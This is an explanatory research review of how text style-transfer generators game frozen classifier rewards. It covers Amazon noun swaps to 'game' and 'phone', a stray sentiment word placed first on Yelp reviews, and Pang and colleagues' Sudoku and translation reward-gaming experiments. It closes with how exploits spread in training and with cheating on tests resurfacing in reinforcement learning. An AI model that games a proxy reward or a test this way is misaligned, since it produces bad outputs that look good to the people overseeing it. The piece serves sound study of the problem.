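# How text generators exploit a fixed style or sentiment classifier used as their training signal

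## How does a frozen classifier train a text generator?

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text to change one attribute, such as sentiment, formality, politeness or an author's manner, while keeping everything else the same. Since 2017 researchers have trained neural networks for this task, and many of those networks learned from a classifier, a second model that estimates which label (such as "positive" or "negative") fits a sentence. The generator, the network that writes the new sentence, receives a reward when the classifier assigns the label the designers chose. A known weakness of this method is that some generators have earned the reward by changing words unrelated to the attribute, such as replacing "oven" with "game" in a review.

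*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) gives a sentiment example in which "the pizza was rather bland" becomes "the pizza was quite delicious". *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018) pairs the informal "Gotta see both sides of the story" with the formal "You have to consider both sides of the story".

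Making an informal sentence formal preserves its meaning, but changing a bland pizza to a delicious one changes the meaning on purpose. For this reason, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, describe sentiment as a content-related attribute outside the linguistic notion of style. Another survey, *Text Style Transfer* (2020), also treats sentiment's status as a style as arguable. Both surveys still include it because the same methods run on any labeled corpus.

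"Content" therefore means whatever in the text does not depend on the target attribute (the property that the rewrite should change), rather than the sentence's whole meaning. In the pizza sentence, the pizza is content, but the verdict on it is not. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a failure to preserve content, in which "The food is delicious" should become "The food is awful", but a model may produce "The movie is bad". Content and sentiment cannot always be separated word by word, though. In another of the paper's examples, the complaint "The only thing I was offered was a free dessert!!!", no single word carries the negative sentiment.

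### Why training relies on scores

A rewriter can be trained on pairs, each a source sentence with a good rewrite, by raising the probability it gives to the rewrite. Such pairs are scarce because somebody has to write them. For their corpus of 110,000 informal and formal pairs, Rao and Tetreault paid crowdworkers to rewrite sentences from the question forum Yahoo Answers, and four experts rejected the poor rewrites. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, still name only a handful of domains with parallel corpora, among them Shakespearean English, formality, biblical prose, medical text and the removal of toxic language. Crowdworkers could not produce the pairs at all for some styles, and Jin and colleagues give the example of rewriting Mark Twain's novels in Hemingway's style.

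Labeled sentences are very easy to collect when they don't need to be paired with a version in the other style. Luo and colleagues labeled Yelp restaurant reviews positive if they had more than three stars and negative if they had fewer. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, trained on about 266,000 positive and 177,000 negative Yelp sentences, none of them paired.

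Because the generator has no reference rewrite to imitate, designers score its output instead. They want the attribute changed, the content kept and the text fluent, and each requirement has a usual measure.

For the attribute it is transfer accuracy, the share of rewritten texts that a classifier assigns to the target attribute.

The most common measure of content preservation is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It computes how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a comparison text, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. The comparison text is a human rewrite if one exists and otherwise the source sentence. The alternative is embedding similarity, in which a model turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In SIM, the version that Liu, Neubig and Wieting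 use, a sentence's vector is the average of the vectors of its word pieces. Replacing a word with a synonym then lowers the score less than it does under BLEU, which counts only exact matches.

Designers measure fluency by perplexity. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which designers take as a sign that the text is natural.

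None of these scores requires a human rewrite, so designers can use them for training as well as evaluation. A score used for training is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the generator is trained to raise in place of the true objective. The true objective is text that a careful human reader would accept as natural, with the attribute changed and the content kept. Reward gaming means raising the proxy reward through outputs that do not serve the true objective. Luo and colleagues warned at the time that reinforcement learning may find an unexpected way to a high reward and lose readability as a result.

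### One training step

Their system, DualRL, shows the procedure in a plain form. Before the main training they fit a classifier to the labeled sentences and give the generator a warm start on rough pairs from a simple template method. Then the loop begins:

1. Draw a source sentence, for example a negative review.
2. Let the generator rewrite it.
3. Feed the rewrite to the classifier, which returns the probability of the target label.
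4. Compute a content reward, here the probability that a second generator, working in the opposite direction, recovers the source.
5. Combine the two numbers and adjust the generator's parameters so that high-reward rewrites become more likely.

Luo and colleagues combine the two rewards with a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either reward is low. Many other systems use a weighted sum.

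Liu and colleagues take the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward:

r = log f(target label | output)

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. The reward is about −4.6 when f is 0.01, −2.3 at 0.10, −0.11 at 0.90 and −0.01 at 0.99. Raising f from 0.01 to 0.10 therefore increases the reward by about 2.3, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. Most of the available reward comes from moving a sentence away from a confident wrong label, and raising f further for a sentence that already has the right label adds very little.

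The classifier receives only the output, not the source sentence, so a glowing review of a pizza scores as well as a glowing review of a film, whatever the original was about. Only the content reward connects the rewrite to its source. It is hard to judge the strength of this connection from the reported weights, because the rewards have different scales. For film reviews, Liu and colleagues multiply the similarity reward by 20 and the classifier reward by 1, but the similarity reward is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, while the classifier reward is a log-probability, which can fall without limit.

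### Getting the signal past discrete words

Step 5 is difficult because the generator's output is made of words, which cannot change by small amounts. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the score, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves it. But the generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017), which describes an early system, explains that this choice blocks the gradient from passing from the classifier back to the generator. There are two common ways around this problem.

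REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does without the gradient of the reward. The generator samples K rewrites y₁ to y_K of a source x, each rewrite gets its reward, and the update follows

(1/K) Σ rₖ ∇ log p(yₖ | x)

where p is the generator's own probability for the rewrite. In words: make each sampled rewrite more likely in proportion to its reward. Upadhyay and colleagues first subtract the average reward, so that only better-than-average samples gain.

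The method works with any score, including ones that have no gradient, but it gives each sentence only a single number. If "the pizza was quite delicious" earns a high reward, the update raises the probability of "the" and "pizza" along with "delicious", and it takes many samples to identify which word made the difference. The system in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) tries to estimate each word's contribution. It completes each unfinished sentence several times at random, averages the scores of the completions, and credits a word with the change in that average. Upadhyay and colleagues considered the gains from such schemes negligible in practice and turned to rewards computed separately for each word.

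The second way is to avoid picking a single word at each position during training. A classifier first turns every word into a vector, its embedding. The designers feed it the average of all words' embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities, instead of one word's embedding. If the generator gives "bland" a probability of 0.6 and "delicious" 0.4, the classifier receives 0.6 times the first vector plus 0.4 times the second. This input varies continuously with the probabilities, so the gradient shows, for each position in the sentence and each word in the vocabulary, whether a little more probability on that word would raise the reward. Liu and colleagues used this method for the classifier reward because it gives a signal per token (a word or piece of a word), and kept REINFORCE for similarity and fluency. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, also feed the classifier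 blends, arguing that REINFORCE gives such noisy estimates that training struggles to converge.

The drawback is that the classifier scores weighted averages of words during training, while the finished system has to output actual words. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) criticizes this mismatch and adds that averaging tends to leave artifacts in the text. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* reduces the mismatch by sharpening the probabilities as training proceeds, until one word has nearly all the weight.

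The classifier's gradient provides a signal at every position, including those of nouns. If the classifier's training data happened to tie some product to the target label, the gradient at "oven" favors that product's name, just as the gradient at "bland" favors "delicious". The classifier reward does not distinguish the legitimate change from the illegitimate one. The result is a content-word swap, in which the generator replaces a word unrelated to the target attribute with one the classifier associates with the target label. Liu and colleagues observed such swaps with "game" and "phone". REINFORCE does not prevent them, since it rewards any sampled sentence that scores well.

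### Frozen and co-trained classifiers

Luo and colleagues freeze the classifier, meaning that they fix its parameters before the generator's training starts. A frozen classifier keeps any mistaken associations throughout that training. A co-trained classifier is updated on the generator's outputs while the generator trains. The 2019 system with the random completions uses a co-trained classifier. Its designers found that training the classifier only beforehand was not enough to get sentences in the target style, so they kept training it to tell the generator's sentences from human ones. Dai and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and training the generator, and one version of their classifier has an extra class for generated text in addition to the classes for the real styles. Liu and colleagues froze the classifier on some datasets and updated it on others.

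Researchers also have to choose which classifier scores the generator for the published results. Jin and colleagues advise against using the training classifier, since a system can overfit or hack it. Liu and colleagues trained against a convolutional network and evaluated with fastText, a simpler classifier built on word embeddings. Upadhyay and colleagues trained against BERT, a pretrained language model, and also evaluated with fastText. Luo and colleagues used the same architecture for training and evaluation. A different evaluation classifier is a weaker safeguard if it learned from the same sentences as the training classifier, as Liu and colleagues' fastText classifier did, because both can pick up the same accidental associations.

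### How rewriting is done now

Most of these systems date from 2017 to 2020 and have since been superseded. Their generators ranged from small recurrent networks to GPT-2, a language model that had 1.5 billion parameters in the version Liu and colleagues used. Today a user can ask a large language model for a more formal or more cheerful version, without a classifier. Where prompting is not precise enough, researchers create the missing training pairs. Liu and Koehn translate sentences in the wanted style into Chinese or German and back, which removes much of the style, and then train an 8-billion-parameter model to turn the results into the originals. They still use a classifier, along with BLEU, to evaluate the model's output, but not to train the model.

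Other recent work also uses such a score during training. Liu and May (2025), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, note that many recent methods are presented as variants of reinforcement learning or of preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, rewrite texts with GPT-4o-mini, keep only the rewrites that a pretrained classifier accepts, and fine-tune a language model on the resulting pairs. They then train it further with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update and is often combined with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. For Yelp reviews, the reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the classifier's probability, 0.3 to typical vocabulary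 and 0.2 to embedding similarity to the source.

Later work applies the same design to longer texts. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a story writer with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several outputs for the same prompt. A fine-tuned judge model computes the style reward, which is a similarity score between the story and a reference text rather than the probability of a label. The overall reward weights style at 0.6, content at 0.3, and completeness at 0.1.

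## What have text rewriters done to satisfy a frozen classifier?

The best documented case comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to reverse the sentiment of sentences from Amazon product reviews. Their training data had nearly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences (about 277,000 and 279,000), but customers had praised some kinds of product far more often than others. The word "game" occurs 58 times in the positive sentences and 7,548 times in the negative ones, while "phone" occurs 8,947 times in the positive sentences and 2,742 times in the negative ones.

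Neither "game" nor "phone" expresses an opinion. But a classifier trained only on labeled sentences cannot learn this from its data, where more than 99% of the occurrences of "game" are in sentences labeled negative. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. The correlation is weaker for "phone", with about three quarters of its occurrences in sentences labeled positive.

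### Ovens into games

Liu and colleagues trained the generator in two stages. In the first, it learned from the classifier reward and a cycle-consistency loss, which is low when the generator can recover the source sentence from its own rewrite. In the second, they dropped this loss and added direct rewards for similarity to the source, fluency and naturalness. The naturalness reward came from another classifier they trained to tell generated sentences from real ones. They ran the second stage twice on the Amazon reviews, once with a frozen sentiment classifier and once with one they kept updating.

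The generator trained with the frozen classifier learned to replace nouns with "game" or "phone". Given the positive sentence "i made beef bolognese in the oven and it turned out wonderfully" to make negative, it wrote "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". It kept "wonderfully", the word a human editor would have changed first. The rewritten sentence is still positive, and it no longer makes sense.

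In the other direction, the generator had to make "don t waste your time or money on these jeans" positive, and it wrote "don t need your time or money on these phones". This time it replaced "waste", a word that carries the complaint, but the result doesn't recommend anything and is about phones instead of jeans. The classifier gave both rewrites high scores.

Swaps of this kind were common. The word "game" occurs 291 times in the generator's rewrites of 500 positive reviews and never in the source sentences. Some rewrites may contain the word twice, so the number of affected rewrites may be slightly lower.

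The printed counts for "phone" are harder to trust. Liu and colleagues report 190 occurrences in rewrites of positive reviews and 4 in rewrites of negative ones. But a generator that uses "phone" to make sentences look positive should add it to rewrites of negative reviews, as it did with the jeans. Their counts for two other systems show that pattern, with 44 and 45 occurrences in rewrites of negative reviews and 13 and 19 in rewrites of positive ones. The two numbers for the exploiting generator may be swapped in the table, and nothing below depends on them.

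### Higher scores than people

The generator reached a transfer accuracy of 83.2% with the frozen classifier and 62.2% with the updated one. Its overlap with human rewrites was almost as high with the frozen classifier (a BLEU score of 29.0, against 30.1 with the updated one), so anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the version trained with the frozen classifier.

Liu and colleagues took their dataset from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), for which crowdworkers had rewritten all the test sentences by hand. The evaluation classifier assigned the target sentiment to only 43.0% of these human rewrites, so the exploiting generator scored almost twice as high as the crowdworkers.

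Classifier error may not fully explain the 43%. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, other crowdworkers gave the human Amazon rewrites an average of 3.7 out of 5 for matching the target sentiment, so some of them probably expressed it only weakly. A score above the human one also doesn't prove reward gaming by itself. On Yelp reviews, the final model of Liu and colleagues scored 94.2% and people 70.7%, and the paper describes no noun swaps there. On Amazon, the score, the printed rewrites and the count of "game" together show that the model gamed the classifier.

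The 83.2% comes from fastText, the evaluation classifier, so the exploit also works on a classifier the generator did not train against. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a third classifier, based on BERT, to check whether the effect depended on the type of classifier. BERT assigned the target sentiment to 51.3% of the human rewrites, 57.6% of those from the generator with the updated classifier, and 70.4% of those from the exploiting generator. The order is the same as with fastText, but the exploiting generator's lead over the human writers fell from 40 points with fastText to 19 with BERT, so the stronger classifier reduced the error by about half. A classifier trained on reviews from another source, where games have no particular reputation, would provide a sharper test, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

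### Did other systems do the same?

*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* reported in 2018 that some Amazon product genres attract mostly praise or mostly complaints. Its systems delete the words that mark the source sentiment and insert words that mark the target sentiment. One of them replaced "worst" with "best" in "this is the worst game i have come across in a long time". The rewrite is good, but positive sentences about games are rare in the training data. The paper's own classifier often misclassified such sentences, and it assigned the target label to only 48.0% of the outputs of the system that human raters liked best.

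In 2018, the imbalance appeared as a problem in evaluation, where it gave competent rewrites low scores. Liu and colleagues added that a generator can learn to exploit the imbalance during training to earn high scores for bad rewrites.

Liu and colleagues also warn that several earlier systems may run the same risk, including DualRL, the system by Luo and colleagues described above. Some of these systems use a frozen classifier, and others treat words that appear much more often in one style than in another as markers of style. Liu and colleagues inferred the risk from how the systems work and did not retrain any of them. They did count words in the published Amazon outputs of two, B-GST and Tag&Gen, which both look for words that mark the source style and generate replacements. The table below combines these counts with transfer accuracy, which covers all 1,000 test sentences in both directions.

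| Rewrites by | "Game" in rewrites of 500 positive reviews | Accuracy with fastText | Accuracy with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Generator, updated classifier | 26 | 62.2% | 57.6% |
| B-GST | 55 | 60.3% | not reported |
| Tag&Gen | 69 | 79.9% | not reported |
| Generator, frozen classifier | 291 | 83.2% | 70.4% |

Every machine system inserted "game" far more often than people did. Systems that inserted it more also tended to score higher, though five rows are too few to establish that the word caused the scores. Judging by the counts for B-GST and Tag&Gen, skewed data may produce some swaps even in systems built around replacing style words. Training against the frozen classifier produced more than four times as many swaps as either system.

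### One word at the front

On Yelp reviews, the generator that Liu and colleagues trained without the fluency reward or the naturalness classifier used a different shortcut. It put a word with strong sentiment at the start of the sentence and changed little or nothing else. Their examples come from a closely related version, which used BLEU as its content reward. That version changed "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one" to "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one".

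The Yelp generator reached a transfer accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 94.2% for the final model. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every output and classified the sentences again, the generator's accuracy fell to 58.4%. Deleting a word can also cause a genuine rewrite to be misclassified, but the final model's accuracy fell only to 88.2% in the same test.

The classifier's verdict depended on the opening word for roughly a third of the outputs. With that word deleted, the outputs still scored 58.4%, compared with 4.1% for unchanged source sentences, so many of them must have contained other changes that shifted the verdict.

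Unlike the Amazon exploit, this one relies on a correct association, since "great" really is a positive word. The classifier errs by giving the word full weight even where it has no connection with the rest of the sentence. Balancing the products in the training data would remove the reason to write "game", but it wouldn't stop a rewriter from adding a stray "great".

It is also less certain that the Yelp classifier was frozen. Liu and colleagues do not list the datasets on which they froze the classifier, but they say that updating it was necessary for Amazon, which suggests that they did not update it for Yelp.

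*Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes an even smaller edit, in systems that encode a sentence as a vector, shift the vector in the direction given by the classifier's gradient, and decode the result into words. The shift can change the classifier's label for the vector while the decoded sentence stays exactly the same. The paper counts this as an attack on the classifier because the sentence was not converted as intended.

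### Soup, senators and spouses

Before the Amazon study, Tian, Hu and Yu (2018) compared several sentiment rewriters on Yelp reviews in *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, including the system from *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*. That system rewrote "the menudo here is perfect" (menudo is a Mexican tripe soup) as "the terrible here is awkward", and "the service was excellent" as "the awful was nasty". Both times it replaced the noun as well as the adjective, so the reader can't tell what is being criticized.

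Tian and colleagues attribute such outputs to the training signal. They think a generator corrected only by a classifier will sometimes replace neutral words with sentiment words to reach a high accuracy. Their view is somewhat more credible because Hu, one of the colleagues, was also the first author of the system they criticize. Still, they support it with a few examples and do not state whether the classifier in that comparison was frozen. The swap also differs from the one on Amazon, because "terrible" does express the target sentiment but wrongly replaces the mention of the soup.

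In the same paper, Tian and colleagues explain that the classifier for political slant pushes the generator to replace politicians' names with names from the other party. The data are Facebook comments on posts by members of the US Congress, each labeled with the party of the member it addresses. Many commenters greet the politician by name, so a name can give the label away. The system also has a training term that preserves nouns, which discourages such changes. Tian and colleagues blame this conflict for a lower BLEU score on political comments than on restaurant reviews (56.6 against 63.3), but they print no political rewrites.

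*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2018) does include examples from the same source of comments. When the target was Republican, its system rewrote a message thanking "attorney general harris" as one thanking "senator scott". A classifier trained beforehand guided the generator. The classifier also received an extra input that marked words typical of one side. The example cannot show that the classifier caused the change, because the generator worked from an encoding of the sentence's French translation, which may lose details such as names. Whether the name counts as content is also debatable, because the label depends on whom the comment addresses.

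Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiments with the gender of review writers also do not separate the classifier's influence from that of the translation step. Their system turned "my wife ordered country fried steak and eggs" into "my husband ordered the chicken salad and the fries", changing the dish as well as the spouse. They told the people judging whether the meaning had survived that they could ignore changed food items.

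The evidence is stronger for a writer's age. *A4NT* (2017) presents a system that disguises who wrote a blog post, for example by making an adult sound like a teenager. In a sentence about how much the writer loves his wife, the generator replaced "wife" with "crush", which changed a fact about his life as well as the style. The classifier's score for an adult author fell from 0.96 to 0.06. The system also swapped "school" with "work" and "class" with "office". The paper lists these changes as a failure that occurs when the subject matter itself indicates the author's age group.

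As on Amazon, the changes also worked on classifiers that had played no part in the training. *A4NT* tested ten of them on the rewritten blogs. Their average F1 score, which combines how many of a group's writers a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns a writer to that group, fell from 0.85 to 0.53, just below the 0.54 expected from random guessing. This is a success for a system meant to protect anonymity, and many of its edits were harmless changes of slang or spelling. But the outside classifiers had learned from the same blogs, so their errors do not show that a human reader would have found the new style convincing.

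*A4NT* alternated between training the generator and training the classifier, so the classifier was not frozen. Content-word swaps can therefore also occur with a co-trained classifier.

*Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a model of stylistic similarity instead of a classifier with fixed labels. The reward rises as the output gets closer to the target author's style and further from the source author's. In preliminary experiments with only these two terms, some generators ended up producing empty or very short texts. An empty text keeps none of the content, but it may have been rewarded because it also has none of the source author's habits. The researchers responded by adding a penalty for differences in length.

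Liu and colleagues describe exploits only on Amazon and Yelp, though they also trained on film reviews and the formality corpus of Rao and Tetreault. On formality, the evaluation classifier accepted more of the human rewrites (84.5%) than of those from their final model (71.8%). One possible reason for the difference is that informal spelling and punctuation give a classifier plenty of genuine evidence, so a model has less to gain from replacing a noun.

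The measured exploits thus come mainly from one research group, which used one kind of generator and found the problem on two datasets. With 1,000 test sentences, the random choice of sentences would typically shift the difference between two accuracies by about two points, so it cannot explain the 21-point gap on Amazon. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, however, so it is unknown how much the gap would vary if the same generators were trained again. They also did not count how many rewrites contained a swapped noun of any kind, so it is unclear how much of the 83.2% came from swaps and how much from real changes of sentiment.

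## Why does a classifier that is accurate on real text fail as a training target?

A classifier's test accuracy is the share of held-out sentences it labels correctly. People wrote those sentences, so test accuracy measures how well the classifier handles human-written text. When the classifier is used to train a generator, each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the generator moves toward whatever text the classifier scores highest, including text nobody would write. The classifier can be wrong about nearly all such text and still have excellent test accuracy, because the test set contains hardly any of it.

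A classifier can follow a seriously wrong rule and still be so accurate that a designer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to object. In the Amazon reviews, for example, the word "game" is so rare in positive reviews that a rule labeling every sentence containing it as negative would mislabel at most 58 of about 556,000 training sentences, or 0.01%. The rule would make no mistakes on the test sentences, where Liu and colleagues counted ten occurrences of "game" in the 500 negative sentences and none in the 500 positive ones.

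The classifiers in that study made many other mistakes. The evaluation classifier, fastText, assigned the opposite label to 21.1% of the unchanged test sentences. But "game" would have been just as useful a cue for a more accurate classifier trained on the same reviews.

### The cheapest edit

Let x be the source sentence, y the rewrite, and d(x, y) a distance between them, such as the number of changed words. Leaving fluency aside, the training described above amounts to choosing y to maximize

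log f(target | y) − λ d(x, y)

where f is again the classifier's probability for the target label and λ is the price of one unit of distance.

A single edit that raises log f by g and the distance by c improves the objective only if g − λc is positive, which means that g/c, the score gain per unit of distance, must exceed λ. As designers raise λ to protect the content, fewer edits meet this condition, and the last to meet it is the edit with the largest gain per unit of distance. Among edits that add the same distance, the best is the one that raises the score most.

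This formula does not refer to style. If replacing a noun raises the score more than replacing an adjective, replacing the noun is the correct solution to the problem the designers wrote down, and a stronger generator will find that solution more reliably.

The logarithm makes this worse because it barely rises once the classifier is fairly confident of the target label. After a successful noun swap, the generator gains little more reward for changing the words that express the opinion.

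### A worked example with "game"

A very simple classifier, for example, could give each word a number, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in negative than in positive sentences, and add up the numbers. Naive Bayes classifiers work roughly like this. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested are all more complex.

For "game" the number is ln(7548/58), or about 4.9 toward negative. The two classes are almost the same size, so no correction for class size is needed. If the words in a sentence like the one about the beef bolognese carry evidence of 3.0 toward positive, all of it from "wonderfully" and none from "oven", the classifier gives the negative label a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%.

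Replacing "oven" with "game" moves the total from 3.0 on the positive side to 1.9 on the negative side. The probability of the negative label rises to about 87%, even though "wonderfully" is still in the sentence. Someone trying to make the sentence negative in meaning would replace "wonderfully" instead, perhaps with "terribly". In the table below, "terribly" is assumed to be as negative as "wonderfully" is positive.

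| Edit | Words changed | Total evidence | Probability of negative | Reward, log f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 toward positive | 5% | −3.05 |
| "oven" to "game" | 1 | 1.9 toward negative | 87% | −0.14 |
| "wonderfully" to "terribly" | 1 | 3.0 toward negative | 95% | −0.05 |
| Both | 2 | 7.9 toward negative | 99.96% | −0.0004 |

Both single edits change one word, so a measure that counts matching words gives them the same score. BLEU also counts matching sequences of words, so it would penalize a change near the end of the sentence less than one in the middle, but that difference is unrelated to sentiment.

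With these assumed numbers, the honest edit scores slightly higher, so the example does not prove that a generator must prefer "game". But the difference is only 0.09, compared with a gain of about 3 from either edit, and the swap works in almost any sentence with a noun. The honest edit requires finding the words that express the opinion and a suitable opposite for them. When several words express the opinion, the honest edit also changes more words and adds more distance, while the swap still changes only one.

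Once the generator has written "game", also replacing "wonderfully" adds only 0.14 to the reward. If the penalty λ for each changed word is higher than 0.14, the second edit is a net loss and the generator keeps "wonderfully", as it did in the real output.

The same calculation gives "phone" a smaller number, ln(8947/2742), or about 1.2 toward positive. Inserting it into a sentence with evidence of 3.0 toward negative would still leave the negative label with a probability of 86%. The generator would have to make another change too, and in the sentence about jeans it also replaced "waste".

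### Mislabeled examples

The Amazon case has one cause: people complained about some products more than others. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two other ways a learned reward can go wrong. People may have mislabeled some of the classifier's training examples, or the examples may not cover the kind of text the generator later produces. The paper tests each of the three causes with a small artificial task, and two of them also with real text.

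The artificial task is Sudoku, a 9-by-9 grid in which no row, column or 3-by-3 block may repeat a digit. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells, read row by row, and fills in the rest. The reward is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. A few lines of code can check whether a grid is actually valid, so the researchers could compare this proxy reward with the true objective for every output. They started each generator from one trained by imitation, then trained it further with REINFORCE and a KL penalty.

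To study labeling errors, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labeled "valid". Of the grids with that label, 500 (0.05% of the million) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7.

During training the reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the generator's outputs were valid, and about 85% ended in 7. A generator trained without the reward, only to imitate the grids labeled valid, produced valid outputs 74.7% of the time, even though its training data included the 500 invalid grids mislabeled as valid.

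The generator exploited a fairly narrow loophole. The classifier rejected all 1,000 grids that ended in 7 but were too short, so ending in 7 was not enough for a grid to be accepted.

More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The 50,000 test grids came from the same collection, so about 25 of them were probably invalid grids ending in 7 that were mislabeled "valid". When the classifier accepted these grids, the accuracy test counted its answers as correct.

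### Correlations that come with the data

In the second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labeled. Of the invalid grids, 99.9% repeated a digit in their last nine cells, so checking those cells is enough to sort almost all the examples. This is a spurious correlation like the one with "game", but a weaker kind of mistake, because having no repeats in those cells is necessary for a valid Sudoku, though not sufficient. The classifier's test accuracy was 99.9%.

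In the first 1,500 steps of training, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids without a repetition in the last nine cells, and 92.8% of them were invalid. Invalid grids with a repetition in those cells earned an average reward of 0.670, invalid grids without one earned 0.983, and valid grids earned 0.999. The generator did not improve further because avoiding the repetition raised the average reward by about 0.31, while getting the rest of the grid right added only another 0.016.

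The choice of invalid examples probably contributed to this. In the experiment with mislabeled grids, 300,000 of the invalid examples were valid grids with two cells swapped, which a classifier can reject only by checking the rules closely. Random invalid grids are much easier to recognize. Sentiment classifiers have a similar gap in their training, because they learn from finished positive and negative reviews, not half-rewritten ones.

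Pang and colleagues also studied Chinese-to-English translation, without planting anything in the data. Experts had marked the most serious errors in a large set of translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each word was free of error. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in this data as free of error. When a translator was trained using the classifier, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, while a translator trained by imitation had reached 23.1.

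In other training runs, the generator overused other words. One was "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the expert-rated text and was free of error about 95% of the time. Where the reference translation had 66 countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission, the generator wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, "in accordance with" began to appear often. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would only lead the generator to overuse others, which might be harder to notice.

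A designer would not have thought to check the word "conduct" in advance. The strength of these correlations in the data is less clear, because most words in a decent translation are error-free and Pang and colleagues do not give the overall share. The reward may also favor additions simply because it sums the scores of individual words, so each extra ellipsis adds nearly a full point.

### Text the classifier never met

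A classifier also has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the correct rule for labeling them is the same. Training a generator is enough to cause this shift, because each update changes the text the classifier scores.

In the Sudoku version, all 400,000 of the classifier's training grids ended in 1. The classifier's test accuracy was 96.5%, and it accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits. The generator's reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of its outputs were valid.

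Pang and colleagues found the same problem in a summarizer. Its task was to write a summary that agrees with every article in a group, and its reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but after the summarizer was trained, more than 90% of its summaries had two or fewer. The paper concedes that a nearly empty summary can count as faithful, so the classifier was arguably right about these outputs. The reward did not require summaries to be informative, which the designers had also wanted.

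The last experiment used BLEURT, a metric trained on experts' ratings of translations, as the reward for a German-to-English translator. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations repeated more than 40% of their three-token sequences. For long source sentences, translations with that much repetition had an average BLEURT score of 42.7 during training, and those with less than 20% repetition averaged 42.3. BLEURT thus did not penalize this repetition, which became more common as training went on. The BLEURT score over the whole test set still rose from 63.9 to 65.5, so training appeared successful by that score alone.

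The Amazon swap combines two of these causes. Reviewers' complaints about games created the correlation, and the classifier's training data probably contained no sentences about cooking dinner in a game. Such sentences, correctly labeled, would have provided evidence against relying on the noun.

### Why small errors grow

Pang and colleagues planted the flaws in the Sudoku experiments and made them as easy to exploit as possible by giving every grid ending in 7 the same wrong label. To demonstrate the effect, they also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest proxy reward. The experiments therefore show that training can make exploiting a tiny error the generator's main behavior, but not how often real datasets contain such errors. Pang and colleagues claim only that reward gaming can happen in text generation, and leave open how easily it does. The translation and summary examples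 are better evidence that such flaws occur naturally, but they are a few selected cases, so they do not give a rate either.

How a rare habit becomes a common one is a matter of simple arithmetic. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the output itself, such as whether it contains a certain word, the equation is

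ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 otherwise, T is the average of s over all outputs, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 1% of a generator's rewrites contain a noun swap and one step doubles their probability. The covariance of s and ω is then 0.01 × (2 − 1) = 0.01, so T rises from 1% to 2%. If later steps have a similar effect, T grows exponentially until the swap is common.

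The equation also implies that a trait cannot grow if no output has it. This limits methods such as REINFORCE, which learn only from sampled sentences. It matters less for systems that pass averaged word vectors to the classifier, such as Liu and colleagues', because their gradient also reaches words that the generator has not yet produced.

A generator can also learn to cheat from its own training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that when just 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a language model showed a way of cheating on a test, the cheating came back during later reinforcement learning and became more frequent.

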